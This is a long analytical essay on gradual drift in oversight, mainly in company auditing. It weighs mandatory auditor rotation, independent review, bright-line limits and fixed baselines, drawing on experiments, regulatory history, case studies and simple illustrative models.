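# Fresh-eyes remedies for gradual drift: auditor rotation, outside review, fixed limits and fixed baselines

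## Gradual drift and the four remedies for it

Gradual drift is a decline that happens in steps too small to draw objection, though the total change would have drawn one if it had happened all at once. It can arise wherever someone watches a practice over time, as when an auditor reads one company's accounts each year, an inspector returns to the same plant, a bank officer renews the same loan, a doctor follows a long course of treatment, or an evaluator checks successive systems from one AI developer. These people tend to compare the latest state with the one before it. Once they have accepted one step, the next looks acceptable too because it is hardly different.

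Four remedies come up often. An organisation can replace the watcher with someone who never approved the earlier steps, in the hope of a fresh look, meaning extra scrutiny. It can keep the watcher and add an independent reviewer. It can set a bright line, a limit chosen in advance that triggers a stated response when crossed, with no new judgement needed. Or it can compare each new state with a fixed baseline, a reference point that doesn't change, instead of a rolling baseline such as last year's figure. Company auditing offers the most evidence on the first remedy, because lawmakers in many countries have required auditors to rotate.

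### The penny-jar experiments

The laboratory evidence that people usually cite for gradual drift comes from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), by the business ethics scholars Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman. In their experiments, paid volunteers, most of them students, acted as watchdogs, deciding whether to sign off on someone else's figures.

In the first study, 76 people saw a photograph of a jar of pennies in each of 16 rounds, with an estimate of the jar's value underneath. They either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. Every jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round, passed the 10% limit in round 4, and reached the same $14 in round 11. Both groups saw identical estimates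 from round 11 to round 16, so any difference in approvals over those six rounds had to come from how the estimates had reached $14.

The pay recreated an auditor's conflict of interest. Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. A computer checked one estimate in ten, and approvers lost $5 if they had approved one that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate that was that far off therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, a small net gain that was the same in both groups.

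Participants who had seen the slow climb approved 52% of the inflated estimates, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. In round 11 alone, the rates were 26% and 3%. Three further studies varied the set-up, mainly to test whether approvers missed the inflation or noticed it and took the money.

| Study | Pay for approvers | Approval after gradual change | Approval after abrupt change |
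|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 people) | Share of each approved estimate | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (74 people; rounds 11 and 12 only) | Share of each approved estimate | 43% | 12% |
| 3 (148 people across both pay schemes) | Share of each approved estimate | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 (65 people) | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and estimated the next four jars themselves, with pay only for estimates close to the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The slow climb had therefore shifted people's idea of what the jar held, but by less than a dollar, even though 59% of the gradual group had just approved $14 in round 12. Much of that approval seems to have come from people who doubted the figure but did not object. Gino and Bazerman concede that participants did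 not fully believe the figures.

Studies 3 and 4 removed the reward for approving. With a flat fee, approval rates fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. People in the gradual condition also decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and completed fewer word fragments with words like "fraud" or "cheat", which Gino and Bazerman took as a sign that dishonesty had not crossed their minds. In study 4, approvers gained only by being right, yet the gradual group still accepted 19% of the inflated estimates, 16 points more than the other group. This gap is the paper's best evidence for a simple failure to notice. However, the significance test for this gap overstates the certainty because it treats 390 decisions as independent, although only 65 people made them.

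### How far to trust this evidence

The paper's results can't be relied on very far, because of doubts about the data rather than the design. According to the paper's entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman never had the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

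The wider doubts about Gino's work began with other papers. Data Colada's *Clusterfake*, the first of four blog posts that each covered a different study, dealt with a 2012 paper on signing honesty statements. Harvard Business School ran its own investigation, and The Atlantic reported that the school's internal report, nearly 1,300 pages long, found that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. She denies any wrongdoing. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). She has filed a motion to revive the breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit*, 2026).

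Harvard's findings concern four papers published between 2012 and 2020, and the penny-jar paper is not one of them. The direct evidence against it is that its co-author cannot produce the data and that a replication failed. The replication was not independent, since an original author took part, but he had little reason to want his own result to fail, so his involvement hardly weakens the evidence. His note gives no sample size or effect estimate, so it is unclear whether the replication found no effect or a small one. There seems to be no published replication by an unconnected team. The percentages in the table deserve no weight as measurements, but the idea behind them is still a reasonable hypothesis, and the jar task is still a decent way to test it.

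*The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports four multi-round studies in which people's own misconduct escalated, and *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) also concerns people who face a series of chances to cheat. Neither paper tests whether someone observing the misconduct accepts it.

A later study, *Why financial executives do bad things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2021), did use real auditors. The 78 auditors, all seniors at two of the four largest firms, read about a controller (the manager who runs a company's accounting) who had booked a suspiciously low warranty cost. Some read that the controller had also broken a minor company rule by giving staff leftover marketing mugs and shirts (the slippery-slope condition), while the rest read that the controller had kept to the rule. The two groups rated the risk of fraud about the same, although auditors did rate it higher when the chief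 financial officer set a harsh tone.

The study is a poor test of whether auditors miss the early steps of a slide. The small step was a single breach with no bearing on the accounts, and the auditors saw it once, on paper, and had approved nothing beforehand. The auditors who were unconcerned about the mugs may also have been right, because in a companion experiment, controllers and executive MBA students who had already chosen to break the gift rule were no more inclined overall to favour understating the warranty cost than those who faced the accounting decision first.

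### What an auditor does, and who pays

A company's managers write its accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. The firm gathers enough evidence to give a public opinion on whether the accounts are free of material error, meaning an error large enough to change an investor's or lender's decision. One partner at the firm is responsible for the audit and leads a team of audit managers and junior staff.

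The team first learns the business and works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. It then tests the company's controls and samples transactions. For instance, it matches invoices to deliveries and writes to banks and customers to confirm balances. When it finds errors, it asks the managers to correct them. If they refuse to correct a material error, the auditor has to say so in the published opinion. Neither side wants that, so they settle most disputes through private negotiation.

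Some figures in a company's accounts are estimates that can't be checked against an invoice. For example, customers will never pay some of the money they owe, known as receivables, so managers estimate the loss and set aside an allowance for bad debts. A smaller allowance means a larger profit. An auditor can test how the managers reached their figure, build a separate estimate from payment records, or look at what customers paid after the year's end. Auditing standards also call for auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out. In practice, most teams begin with last year's working papers.

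The company under audit pays for the audit. In the United States, the audit committee of a listed company, a group of directors from outside management, hires the auditor and approves the fee. This puts some distance between the auditor and the managers, but Gino and Bazerman describe how an accounting firm that reports a client's mismanagement risks displeasing the client and losing a lucrative contract.

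### One allowance over ten years

In an invented example, customers owe a company $100 million every year, and the company starts with an allowance of 5.0% of receivables, or $5 million. Each year the managers lower the rate by 0.2 percentage points. The auditor queries only changes of more than 0.5 points from the previous year.

| Year | Allowance | Fall since last year | Fall since the start |
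|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.2 | 2.0 |

After ten years the allowance is 3.0%, the company has reported $2 million more profit than it would have at the old rate, and the auditor has never asked a question. If the managers had proposed the whole cut in one year, it would have been four times the tolerance.

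The allowance first falls below a bright line at 4% in year 6. Its change exceeds the auditor's own tolerance of 0.5 points in year 3, if measured from the original 5.0% instead of from the previous year's figure. The fixed baseline catches the drift earlier here only because of the numbers chosen, since the allowance also falls below a 4.5% floor in year 3. There are statistical methods for setting a threshold that catches drift without constant false alarms.

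Suppose a new auditor arrives in year 6 and opens last year's file, which shows 4.0%. This year's figure is 3.8%, a change of 0.2 points, so she passes it, as her predecessor would have done. She catches the fall only if she rebuilds the estimate from the payment records without relying on the file. An independent reviewer who sees only the two latest figures would also miss the fall, but one who asks for the whole series would see it immediately.

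Each of these alarms prompts a question that nobody would otherwise have asked, but none of them proves that the allowance is wrong. Customers may have become more reliable, in which case 3.0% is about right and 5.0% would now be too cautious.

The example also doesn't depend on psychology. Even if everyone in it were alert and honest, a rule that compares each year with the last would miss any decline that is slow enough. Gradual drift is therefore still worth worrying about after the collapse of the penny-jar results. But those results were also the evidence that watchers' minds adapt, and the case for replacing people depends on that evidence more than the case for changing the comparison does.

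### Failing to notice and staying silent

An auditor who has signed off on the allowance for five years may never have noticed the fall. Or she may have noticed it in year 4 but did not object, because she thought about the fee and how awkward it would be to challenge something she had approved three times. An outsider can't tell these two cases apart, but the remedies work differently on them.

A fixed baseline helps an auditor who did not notice the drift. It gives an auditor who noticed and kept quiet no new reason to speak, although it does leave a figure on file that somebody else may read. A fixed limit goes further because noticing the drift no longer depends on the auditor's judgment, and staying silent breaks a rule. The limit is still vulnerable to whoever has the power to move it.

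A new auditor may bring both attention that has not adapted and different incentives. The new auditor in year 6 has no past approvals to defend, which removes one motive for silence. But her firm will want to keep the client, whether it is the same firm or a new one, so her interest in the fee is much the same as her predecessor's. A reviewer can have different incentives without a fresh view of the work. If the reviewer's pay does not depend on this client, he can say what the lead partner would rather not, but he may know only what the team chose to write down.

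### Measuring audit quality

Audit quality is the chance that an audit finds and reports a material error. It is the product of two probabilities:

quality = P(the auditor finds the error) × P(the auditor reports it, once found)

An auditor who finds 80% of material errors and reports half of them gets a score of 40%, the same as an auditor who finds half and reports 80% of them. The score therefore doesn't show whether an auditor's main problem is finding errors or reporting them. Researchers can't observe the score directly, because nobody has a list of all the errors there were to find, so they use proxies.

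The most concrete measure is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it had already published. A restatement shows that the audit let an error through. But only errors that someone later discovers are counted, so a low number of restatements can mean that audits were good or that nobody was looking. Restatements are also rare and can come years after the error. They can mislead research on rotation in particular, because when a new auditor finds a predecessor's mistake, the restatement comes just after the change, and a careless researcher would blame the new auditor.

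Discretionary accruals are available for far more companies. Accruals are the gap between reported profit and the cash that the business brought in, and they include estimates such as the bad-debt allowance. In a common version of the method, researchers take companies in the same industry and year and fit an equation of this kind, with every quantity divided by total assets:

accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property, plant and equipment) + residual

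The residual is the discretionary part, the portion of profit that rests on management's estimates beyond what the model predicts. Researchers take a large residual as a sign of manipulation, but fast growth, a merger or a bad year can also produce one in honest accounts. Slow drift barely changes the residual. The invented company's yearly trim adds $0.2 million to profit. If its total assets were $500 million, that would be 0.04% of assets, far below the ordinary scatter of the residuals.

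Some studies instead compare going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year, with later failures. This comparison reflects auditors' willingness to report bad news more closely than the other measures do. However, it applies only to companies in visible trouble, and a company's survival after a warning does not show that the warning was mistaken.

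Regulators' inspections measure the work more directly, because inspectors read the audit files. Inspectors choose many of those files because they look risky, so the results do not represent the average audit. A deficiency usually means that the auditor gathered too little evidence, and the accounts may still have been correct. Researchers use audit fees and hours as signs of effort, but a higher fee can reflect a riskier client or a better negotiator rather than more work.

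## The case for changing the auditor

Regulators who want companies to change auditors have argued mainly that the company being audited pays the auditor, and secondarily that a new auditor brings fresh attention. In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, published a concept release, a request for comments before any rule exists, on whether to limit how many years in a row one firm may audit the same company. The PCAOB (2011) noted that supporters expect a limit to free auditors from much of their clients' pressure and to allow "a fresh look at the company's financial reporting".

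In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, the board's chairman, James Doty (2011), gave most weight to the pressure auditors face because their clients pay them. He called this a "fundamental conflict" and presented firm rotation as a way to offset it. In more than eight years of inspections, his staff had identified hundreds of audit failures and had seen auditors advertise themselves to potential clients as partners in achieving the clients' goals. But he conceded that inspectors usually see only the working papers and cannot always trace a failure to lost objectivity.

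Hitchcock (2011), in *PCAOB Issues Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, added that the board's research into the causes of audit failures was incomplete and had so far been inconclusive. She was writing for Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, which opposed rotation and had clients to lose, but the concept release itself acknowledged that some failures might come from inexperience or short staffing. The American case for rotation was therefore an inference from auditors' incentives, which can justify a rule but does not show how many failures the rule would prevent.

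The European Commission's *Audit Policy* (2010), a consultation paper written after the financial crisis, objected to companies keeping the same audit firm for decades. European law already made firms rotate their lead partners, but the Commission thought the threat of familiarity persisted. It proposed to consider firm rotation, and wanted partners to rotate as well, so that a partner could not join the new firm and bring the client along. A year later, in its reform proposal, the Commission said the lack of regular tendering and rotation had deprived audits of professional scepticism, a firmer causal claim than Doty had made.

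Part of the European case for rotation was about competition, since the four largest firms collected over 90% of listed companies' audit fees in most member states. This has little to do with drift, because it would be a reason to rotate even if every audit were perfect. Rotation also hasn't worked very well for this purpose. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, found that a few large firms still dominate the market.

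### Four ways a change could help

The simplest argument is that a newcomer has not adapted to the earlier steps in the drift. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms every five to seven years so that "fresh and skeptical eyes" would always be looking at the numbers. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 107-205*, which explains the 2002 bill that became the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, quotes him. Changing the auditor is a remedy for failing to notice drift, so the collapse of the penny-jar results weakens the case for it the most. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported that researchers studying partner rotation in the United States found "only limited evidence of fresh-look benefits".

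A new auditor also has no past mistake to admit. An auditor who objects to something she previously approved may have to explain her earlier approvals to a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, which gives her a reason to stay silent even when she sees the problem. Replacing her removes that incentive, but this works much better when the company changes audit firms than when the same firm assigns a new partner. The new partner didn't sign the earlier opinions, but his firm did, and objecting could embarrass a colleague who may work nearby.

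Rotation may also change how the outgoing auditor behaves before its successor arrives. John Biggs, who ran the American pension company TIAA-CREF from 1993 to 2002, called rotation a kind of real-time peer review. In Hamilton's (2012) summary of his argument, an auditor who knows that another firm will go through the working papers wants them complete, with every problem clearly resolved. Biggs applied this to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He thought its auditor, Arthur Andersen, would probably have made sure that the transactions were transparent if it had known in 1996 that a rival would take over in 1997 and read everything.

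The prospect of a successor reading the file also works mostly through incentives, because it gives an auditor who noticed a problem a reason to deal with it. It may help auditors a little to notice problems they had missed, since anyone preparing a file for a stranger has to explain judgements that had become routine. But the successor has to read the old papers closely for this to work, and an auditor can make a file look complete without correcting the accounts. In a market with four large firms, each expects to take over clients from the other three and to hand clients over to them, so each has some reason to go easy on a predecessor.

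The last argument is that a limited term gives the auditor less to gain from pleasing the client. Biggs told the Senate that an audit relationship with no end is worth an enormous amount to the audit firm, that a limited term cuts that value by two-thirds or more, and that little value is left in the final year of a five-year term. This argument concerns only incentives, which make no difference if the auditor has not noticed the drift.

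TIAA-CREF changed audit firms twice during Biggs's decade there, and he said that this strengthened the audit, prompted a healthy review of the company's financial practices and did not raise fees. As a buyer of audits, he is a more disinterested witness than the firms that sell them, but this is one chief executive's account of one company.

### What a term limit takes away

Biggs's two-thirds can be checked with a short calculation. Suppose a client would otherwise pay the same fee every year forever, and the audit firm discounts future money at a rate r. A limit of n years removes this share of the relationship's present value:

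share removed = 1 / (1 + r)^n

At a discount rate of 8%, a five-year limit removes 68%, so Biggs was about right for the term he had in mind. A ten-year limit removes 46%.

However, many clients leave anyway. Doty cited a count by the research firm Glass Lewis that found nearly 52% of American public companies voluntarily changed auditors between 2003 and 2006, or very roughly one in six each year. If an audit firm expects to lose a client at that rate whatever the law requires, the fees from distant years were never worth much to it, so a limit removes far less value. The formula then becomes ((1 − p) / (1 + r))^n, where p is the yearly chance of losing the client.

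| Term limit | Value removed if the client would never leave | Value removed if one client in six leaves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 68% | 27% |
| 10 years | 46% | 7% |
| 20 years | 21% | under 1% |

The figures assume a constant fee and ignore the cost of starting a new audit, so only the pattern matters. A limit changes the incentive most when it is short and the client is stable. Doty was concerned about the largest firms' long associations with their major clients, for which the left-hand column is probably more accurate. But even for those clients, a 20-year limit changes the incentive little.

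The two benefits of rotation, fresh attention and less pressure to please the client, are never at their strongest at the same time. A new firm's attention is freshest when it arrives and weakens every year after. But in the first year of a ten-year term, the firm also has ten years of fees to protect, and the client can still threaten to dismiss it. That pressure eases only as the term runs out.

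Harold Williams, another former SEC chairman, suggested a way around this to the Senate. Companies would hire their auditor for a fixed term of five or seven years and could not end the contract early. The auditor would not have to fear dismissal during the term, though it might still hope to sell the client other services. Most later rotation laws set a maximum term but don't guarantee a minimum of five or seven years.

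### Carillion and Wirecard

Carillion was a British construction and outsourcing company that went into liquidation in January 2018. KPMG had audited it since its creation in 1999 and had earned about £29 million in audit fees over the 19 years. In March 2017 KPMG approved its 2016 accounts. In July Carillion announced an £845 million write-down, largely on construction contracts whose profits it had overestimated. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 over its Carillion audits. The regulator found that KPMG had not properly challenged management's judgements about contracts or about whether the company could stay in business.

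This case is close to the ideal example for advocates of rotation. Profit on a long construction contract depends on yearly estimates of the final cost, much as the invented company's profit depended on its bad-debt allowance, and an auditor can get used to optimistic estimates. The case also supports the European Commission's doubts about partner rotation. KPMG changed the lead partner between the 2013 and 2014 audits, but the regulator's main criticisms concern the new partner's audits, for 2014 to 2016.

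Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had audited it for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had skipped the routine step of getting confirmation directly from a Singapore bank said to hold much of the cash, and had relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

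Wirecard fits gradual drift less well, because someone invented the cash. Still, an auditor could have grown used to weak evidence, and a firm arriving halfway through might have insisted on hearing from the bank. KPMG, which Wirecard hired for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that much of the company's reported business was real. But KPMG had instructions to investigate specific allegations, which an ordinary new auditor would not have, so we can't attribute its result to its being new.

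Carillion and Wirecard show what a long-serving auditor can miss, but they don't show that long tenure caused the failures or how often a new auditor would have caught the problems. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 large companies have had the same auditor for over ten years, and that 1% of companies collapse over bad accounts whether their auditor is new or not. Seven of the ten collapses will follow a long tenure, and each will make a persuasive story, even though tenure made no difference. A better test is to compare the failure rate among companies with long-serving auditors with the rate among similar companies with newer ones. The companies need to be similar because large, old companies tend to keep their auditors longer and also make bigger headlines when they fail.

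Carillion and Wirecard also do little to support the limits that lawmakers have adopted. A 20-year limit would not yet have removed KPMG from Carillion, and a ten-year limit would have removed EY from Wirecard only at about the time the fraud came out. Advocates who rely on these cases should want a limit closer to five or six years.

### The American compromise

In 2002, several Senate witnesses asked for rotation of audit firms, with terms ranging from five to ten years, while others warned that this would raise costs and weaken audits. Congress chose partner rotation instead. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, neither the lead partner nor the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, may serve the same client for more than five years in a row. The U.S. Senate report justified this with Levitt's phrase about fresh and skeptical eyes, although Levitt had said he wanted to change the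 firm and "not just the partners". Partner rotation addressed the need for fresh eyes but did not change the firm's financial interest in keeping the client.

Congress asked its audit agency, the GAO, to study firm rotation. The GAO concluded in 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the extra cost and the lost knowledge, and that regulators needed several years' experience of the new law before deciding. The 2011 concept release reopened the question on that basis. More than 600 comment letters had arrived by early 2012 (Tysiac, 2012, *PCAOB reopens comment period on audit firm rotation concept release*), and The Accountant quoted two board members as saying that most commenters were opposed.

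In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would have barred the board from requiring firm rotation. The Senate never passed it, but in February 2014 Doty said the board had no active project on term limits. The United States kept only the five-year partner limit. The board dropped the idea without trying it, so its decision is evidence more about politics and expected costs than about how rotation works.

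### Europe's ten years, and the exceptions

Italy has the longest experience with firm rotation, which it introduced for listed companies in the mid-1970s with a maximum of nine years. Hitchcock wrote that some countries had reversed their position "after experiencing the implementation", without naming them. Spain had almost no such experience, because it adopted a nine-year limit in 1988 and repealed it in 1995, before the limit had forced companies to change auditors.

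In 2011 the Commission proposed limiting auditors' terms to six years, or nine for companies that hired two firms to audit jointly. The regulation the EU adopted in 2014, which took effect in 2016, allows ten. It covers public-interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Member states may set a shorter limit or permit extensions, to a total of 20 years if the company holds a public tender and 24 if it uses joint auditors. Companies that already had long-serving auditors got several years to comply.

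A 2017 Board Agenda article sponsored by the audit firm Mazars described how governments used these options. Most allowed 20 years with a tender. Italy and Portugal chose nine years, Bulgaria seven and Poland five, while Ireland and the Netherlands were among those that kept to ten with no extension. Poland's limit rose to ten years in 2020, and Germany, which had allowed extensions, withdrew them in a 2021 law passed in response to Wirecard. The EU regulation put Spain back under a rotation rule.

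A tender halfway through a 20-year engagement is a weak substitute for changing the auditor. The incumbent may compete and win, and the same people can then continue auditing a client whose past accounts they approved. The tender may even increase the pressure to please the client, who is about to choose the auditor.

### South Korea, South Africa and India

In 2006, South Korea began limiting companies to six years with the same audit firm, but it dropped the limit a few years later. After a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, it adopted a more radical rule in a law that took effect in 2018. A listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, and the financial regulator then designates one for the next three. The designated auditor is new to the company, which did not choose it and can't easily replace it, so any improvement could come from fresh attention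 or from different incentives. In 2024 the regulator said it would let companies with strong governance postpone designation.

In 2017, South Africa's audit regulator announced a ten-year limit on how long a company could keep the same audit firm. Its chief executive pointed to companies that had kept one firm for 100 years. The finance minister backed the rule, according to SAnews' *Government supports audit firm rotation rule* (2017), though he worried that it would do little at first to open the profession to black-owned firms. The rule took effect in April 2023, but the Supreme Court of Appeal set it aside that May because the regulator had no legal power to make it. The court did not decide whether rotation improves audits.

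India's Companies Act of 2013 limits an individual auditor to one five-year term and a firm to two, after which the firm must wait five years before returning. The first large round of changes came around 2017, so the second is now under way. According to Mint, more than 600 companies have changed auditors or will do so between the financial years 2026 and 2029. Audit firms are hiring data scientists and fraud specialists to win the work, which may well improve the audits. But competing for the work also means that the new auditor starts by persuading the client to choose it.

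A term limit is also less effective if the audit firm can sell the client other services as soon as the audit ends. India's Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 would bar an audit firm from selling non-audit services to a company or its subsidiaries for three years after the firm's last audit of that company. The Financial Express reported strong objections from senior auditors, who predicted that companies' compliance costs would rise by 20% to 30% and that businesses would have to use weaker advisers.

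One of those objections is a strong argument for the bill. An official at one of the four largest firms said that large firms "often rely on future advisory revenue from the same client" and would charge more for audits without it. If so, an auditor in the last year of a ten-year term still has a good reason to keep the client happy, and Biggs's calculation overstates what the term limit achieves. The government introduced the bill in March 2026, and Business Standard reported that a parliamentary committee returned it on 3 August with recommended changes. India's central bank already applies a one-year cooling-off period to bank auditors.

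## The case for keeping the auditor

Opponents of rotation argue that term limits make companies throw away knowledge an audit depends on. Over several years, an auditor learns about one company's business, systems and people, and most of this client-specific knowledge is useless to her once she leaves. If it matters more than a fresh perspective for finding errors, mandatory rotation will let more errors through, even if every new auditor is alert and honest.

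### What a newcomer doesn't know

An auditor has to know what is normal for a client before she can see what is abnormal. Suppose shops always owe a toy maker three times as much in December as in June, because they stock up for Christmas and pay in the new year. A newcomer will probably query the December figure and waste a day on it. If the managers invent some December sales to hide a poor season, the total will match earlier Decembers and the newcomer will have no reason to look further. An auditor in her sixth year knows roughly what each shop orders, so she would notice a large balance from an unfamiliar customer.

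A new auditor also depends on the managers to explain the business, and they have the most reason to mislead her. When she asks why a figure moved, she can't easily tell a true answer from a false but plausible one. Her predecessor might have remembered that the managers gave a different reason two years earlier.

This argument also applies to gradual drift. An auditor who saw the invented company's original 5.0% allowance may remember it, but her replacement in year 6 never saw it. Frequent rotation could therefore make drift harder to catch. But a long-serving auditor helps only if she still finds the change striking, and advocates of rotation doubt that she does.

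The last argument for keeping the auditor is that a firm that knows it is about to leave has less reason to invest in its work. Suppose a firm could spend $300,000 on a better way of testing one client's stock records, which would save it $60,000 a year. The investment would take five years to pay for itself, so a firm with three years left has no financial reason to make it. Biggs expected auditors to be most honest in the final years of a term, because they have little left to gain from pleasing the client. Opponents expect them to be laziest then, for much the same reason, and both predictions could be right.

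### What auditors and their clients told the GAO

*Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the General Accounting Office (GAO) study of firm rotation for Congress, reports how people who perform and buy audits responded to these arguments. The GAO surveyed all 97 accounting firms with at least ten SEC-registered clients, and 74 replied. It also sampled 330 public companies from the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, and received answers from 201 chief financial officers and 191 audit committee chairs.

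| View | Audit firms | Chief financial officers |
|---|---|---|
| The costs of firm rotation would probably exceed the benefits | 85% | 92% |
| The risk of an audit failure is higher in an auditor's early years | 79% | 79% |
| A long relationship does not raise the risk of an audit failure | 69% | 73% |
| Partners now feel moderate or stronger pressure to keep the client | 28% | 33% |
| Partners would still feel that pressure under firm rotation | 18% | 18% |

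The questionnaires in GAO's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Study* (2004) defined an audit as a failure only if the accounts contained a material misstatement and the auditor fell short of professional standards in failing to find it or deal with it.

About 95% of the audit firms thought knowing the client was of great or very great importance for detecting misstatements. Of the firms and companies that expressed a view, more than 83% said a new auditor needs at least two to three years to become familiar with a company. Half the finance chiefs expected a new auditor to be no more or less likely to find problems the old one had missed.

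About 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other work toward the end of their term with a client, and most of those firms thought this would raise the risk of an audit failure. But among the firms that expected shorter terms under rotation, 64% said the change probably wouldn't weaken their incentive to invest in understanding clients.

The GAO also estimated what changing auditors would cost. A first-year audit costs 21% to 39% more than a repeat audit of the same client. The other costs are percentages of that higher first-year fee: 6% to 11% for the audit firm's marketing, 1% to 14% for choosing the auditor, and 11% to 39% for the company's own work in helping the new auditor. Together, the higher fee and these other costs add 43% to 128% to a normal year's audit costs, with a weighted average of 102%. These figures are forecasts, not measurements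 from real rotations, and the GAO offered them only as an illustration.

Even a doubled cost is small for a large company, so opponents of rotation have to rely on their argument about quality. Audit fees averaged 0.04% of operating costs at the larger companies the GAO checked. At that rate, a company with operating costs of $10 billion would pay about $4 million for an audit and about $4 million more in the year it changed auditors. Spread over a ten-year term, the extra cost is about $400,000 a year. Accounting Today quoted one advocate of rotation who could "vouch from my experience that the costs can be managed". FEE, a European accountancy body that opposed rotation, agreed that cost should not decide the matter, according to Accountancy Age's *Audit rotation threatens quality*.

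### How far to trust the answers

The audit firms and their clients had a stake in these answers. Large American companies had kept the same audit firm for 22 years on average, so a term limit threatened very long streams of fees. Chief financial officers would have had to train each new auditor, and they are responsible for the accounts that a tougher auditor might challenge. The GAO thought the likely costs had clearly influenced both groups' opposition. Even the admission about moving the best staff, though unflattering to the firms, helps their case against rotation.

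Respondents also had little experience of what they were predicting. About 99% of the large companies had no rotation policy. Most had rarely or never changed auditors, or had changed recently because Arthur Andersen collapsed.

Most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates the GAO interviewed also opposed a rotation rule at the time, so self-interest doesn't explain all of the opposition. Some worried that new auditors would attack reasonable judgements they didn't understand, with nobody from the old firm there to explain them. Others doubted that the largest firms' methods differed enough for a new firm to bring a much fresher view. Professional bodies later reached similar conclusions, but they represent auditors. The Accountant reported that a review by academics for the Scottish accountants' institute found no conclusive evidence that rotation improves audits and warned that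 it could harm them.

The GAO's only data on actual audits weakly favor changing auditors. Andersen's collapse in 2002 forced many companies to change firms at once. Of the 204 Fortune 1000 companies that changed auditors that year, 3.9% restated their 2002 accounts because of error or fraud, compared with 1.2% of the companies that did not change. For 2001 the rates were 10.7% and 2.5%, but only 28 companies had changed. New auditors may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes, but the GAO usually couldn't tell who had found an error, or whether they had found it before or after the change. Andersen's former clients were also under unusual suspicion, so someone might have found their errors even without a change of auditor. With only eight restatements among the companies that changed in 2002, the evidence for a fresh look is slight and doesn't refute the argument from knowledge.

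### A model of knowledge and noticing

An invented model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose an auditor finds an error in year t of her term only if she knows the client well enough to recognise it and is still alert enough to notice it:

detection = knowledge × noticing

knowledge = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5^(t−1)

noticing = 1 − d × (t − 1)

Knowledge starts at 60%, and the missing part halves each year, so it reaches 90% in year 3. Noticing starts at 100% and falls by a fixed amount, d, each year as the auditor gets used to the client. If d is 0.03, detection is 60% in the first year, peaks at 86% in the fourth and falls to 73% by the tenth. A company that changes auditors on a fixed schedule gets the average detection rate over each auditor's term.

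| Length of term | Average detection if d = 0.01 | Average detection if d = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 76% | 74% |
| 5 years | 83% | 79% |
| 7 years | 86% | 80% |
| 10 years | 88% | 79% |
| 13 years | 88% | 76% |
| 20 years | 87% | 68% |

The average is highest with a term of about 7 years when d is 0.03 and about 13 years when d is 0.01. If noticing never fades, the company should never change its auditor. The right term therefore depends on how fast noticing fades. Advocates of short terms are in effect claiming that d is large, and opponents that it is close to zero. The penny-jar experiments would have been some reason to think that d isn't zero, but they didn't hold up.

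The averages are fairly flat around their peaks, so a lawmaker could choose a tolerable limit without knowing d precisely. A ten-year term falls short of the best possible average by about one point at the higher rate of decay and by less than half a point at the lower one. A 20-year term is riskier, because it falls about 12 points short if d is 0.03.

All of these numbers are made up, and the model covers only whether an auditor finds errors, not whether she reports them. It therefore leaves out the argument that a limited term weakens her motive to please the client, which would favour shorter terms. It also leaves out the cost of changing auditors, which would favour longer ones. And it treats all errors alike, although an auditor may lose her ability to notice slow drift much faster than her ability to notice a sudden fraud. If so, no single term would suit both.

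### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America disowned a document that showed a subsidiary holding €3.95 billion in cash. Italy already required companies to change audit firms. According to The CFO's *Whose turn next?* (2004), some experts believed that this rule had helped to uncover wrongdoing, while others thought the scandal showed that rotation was pointless.

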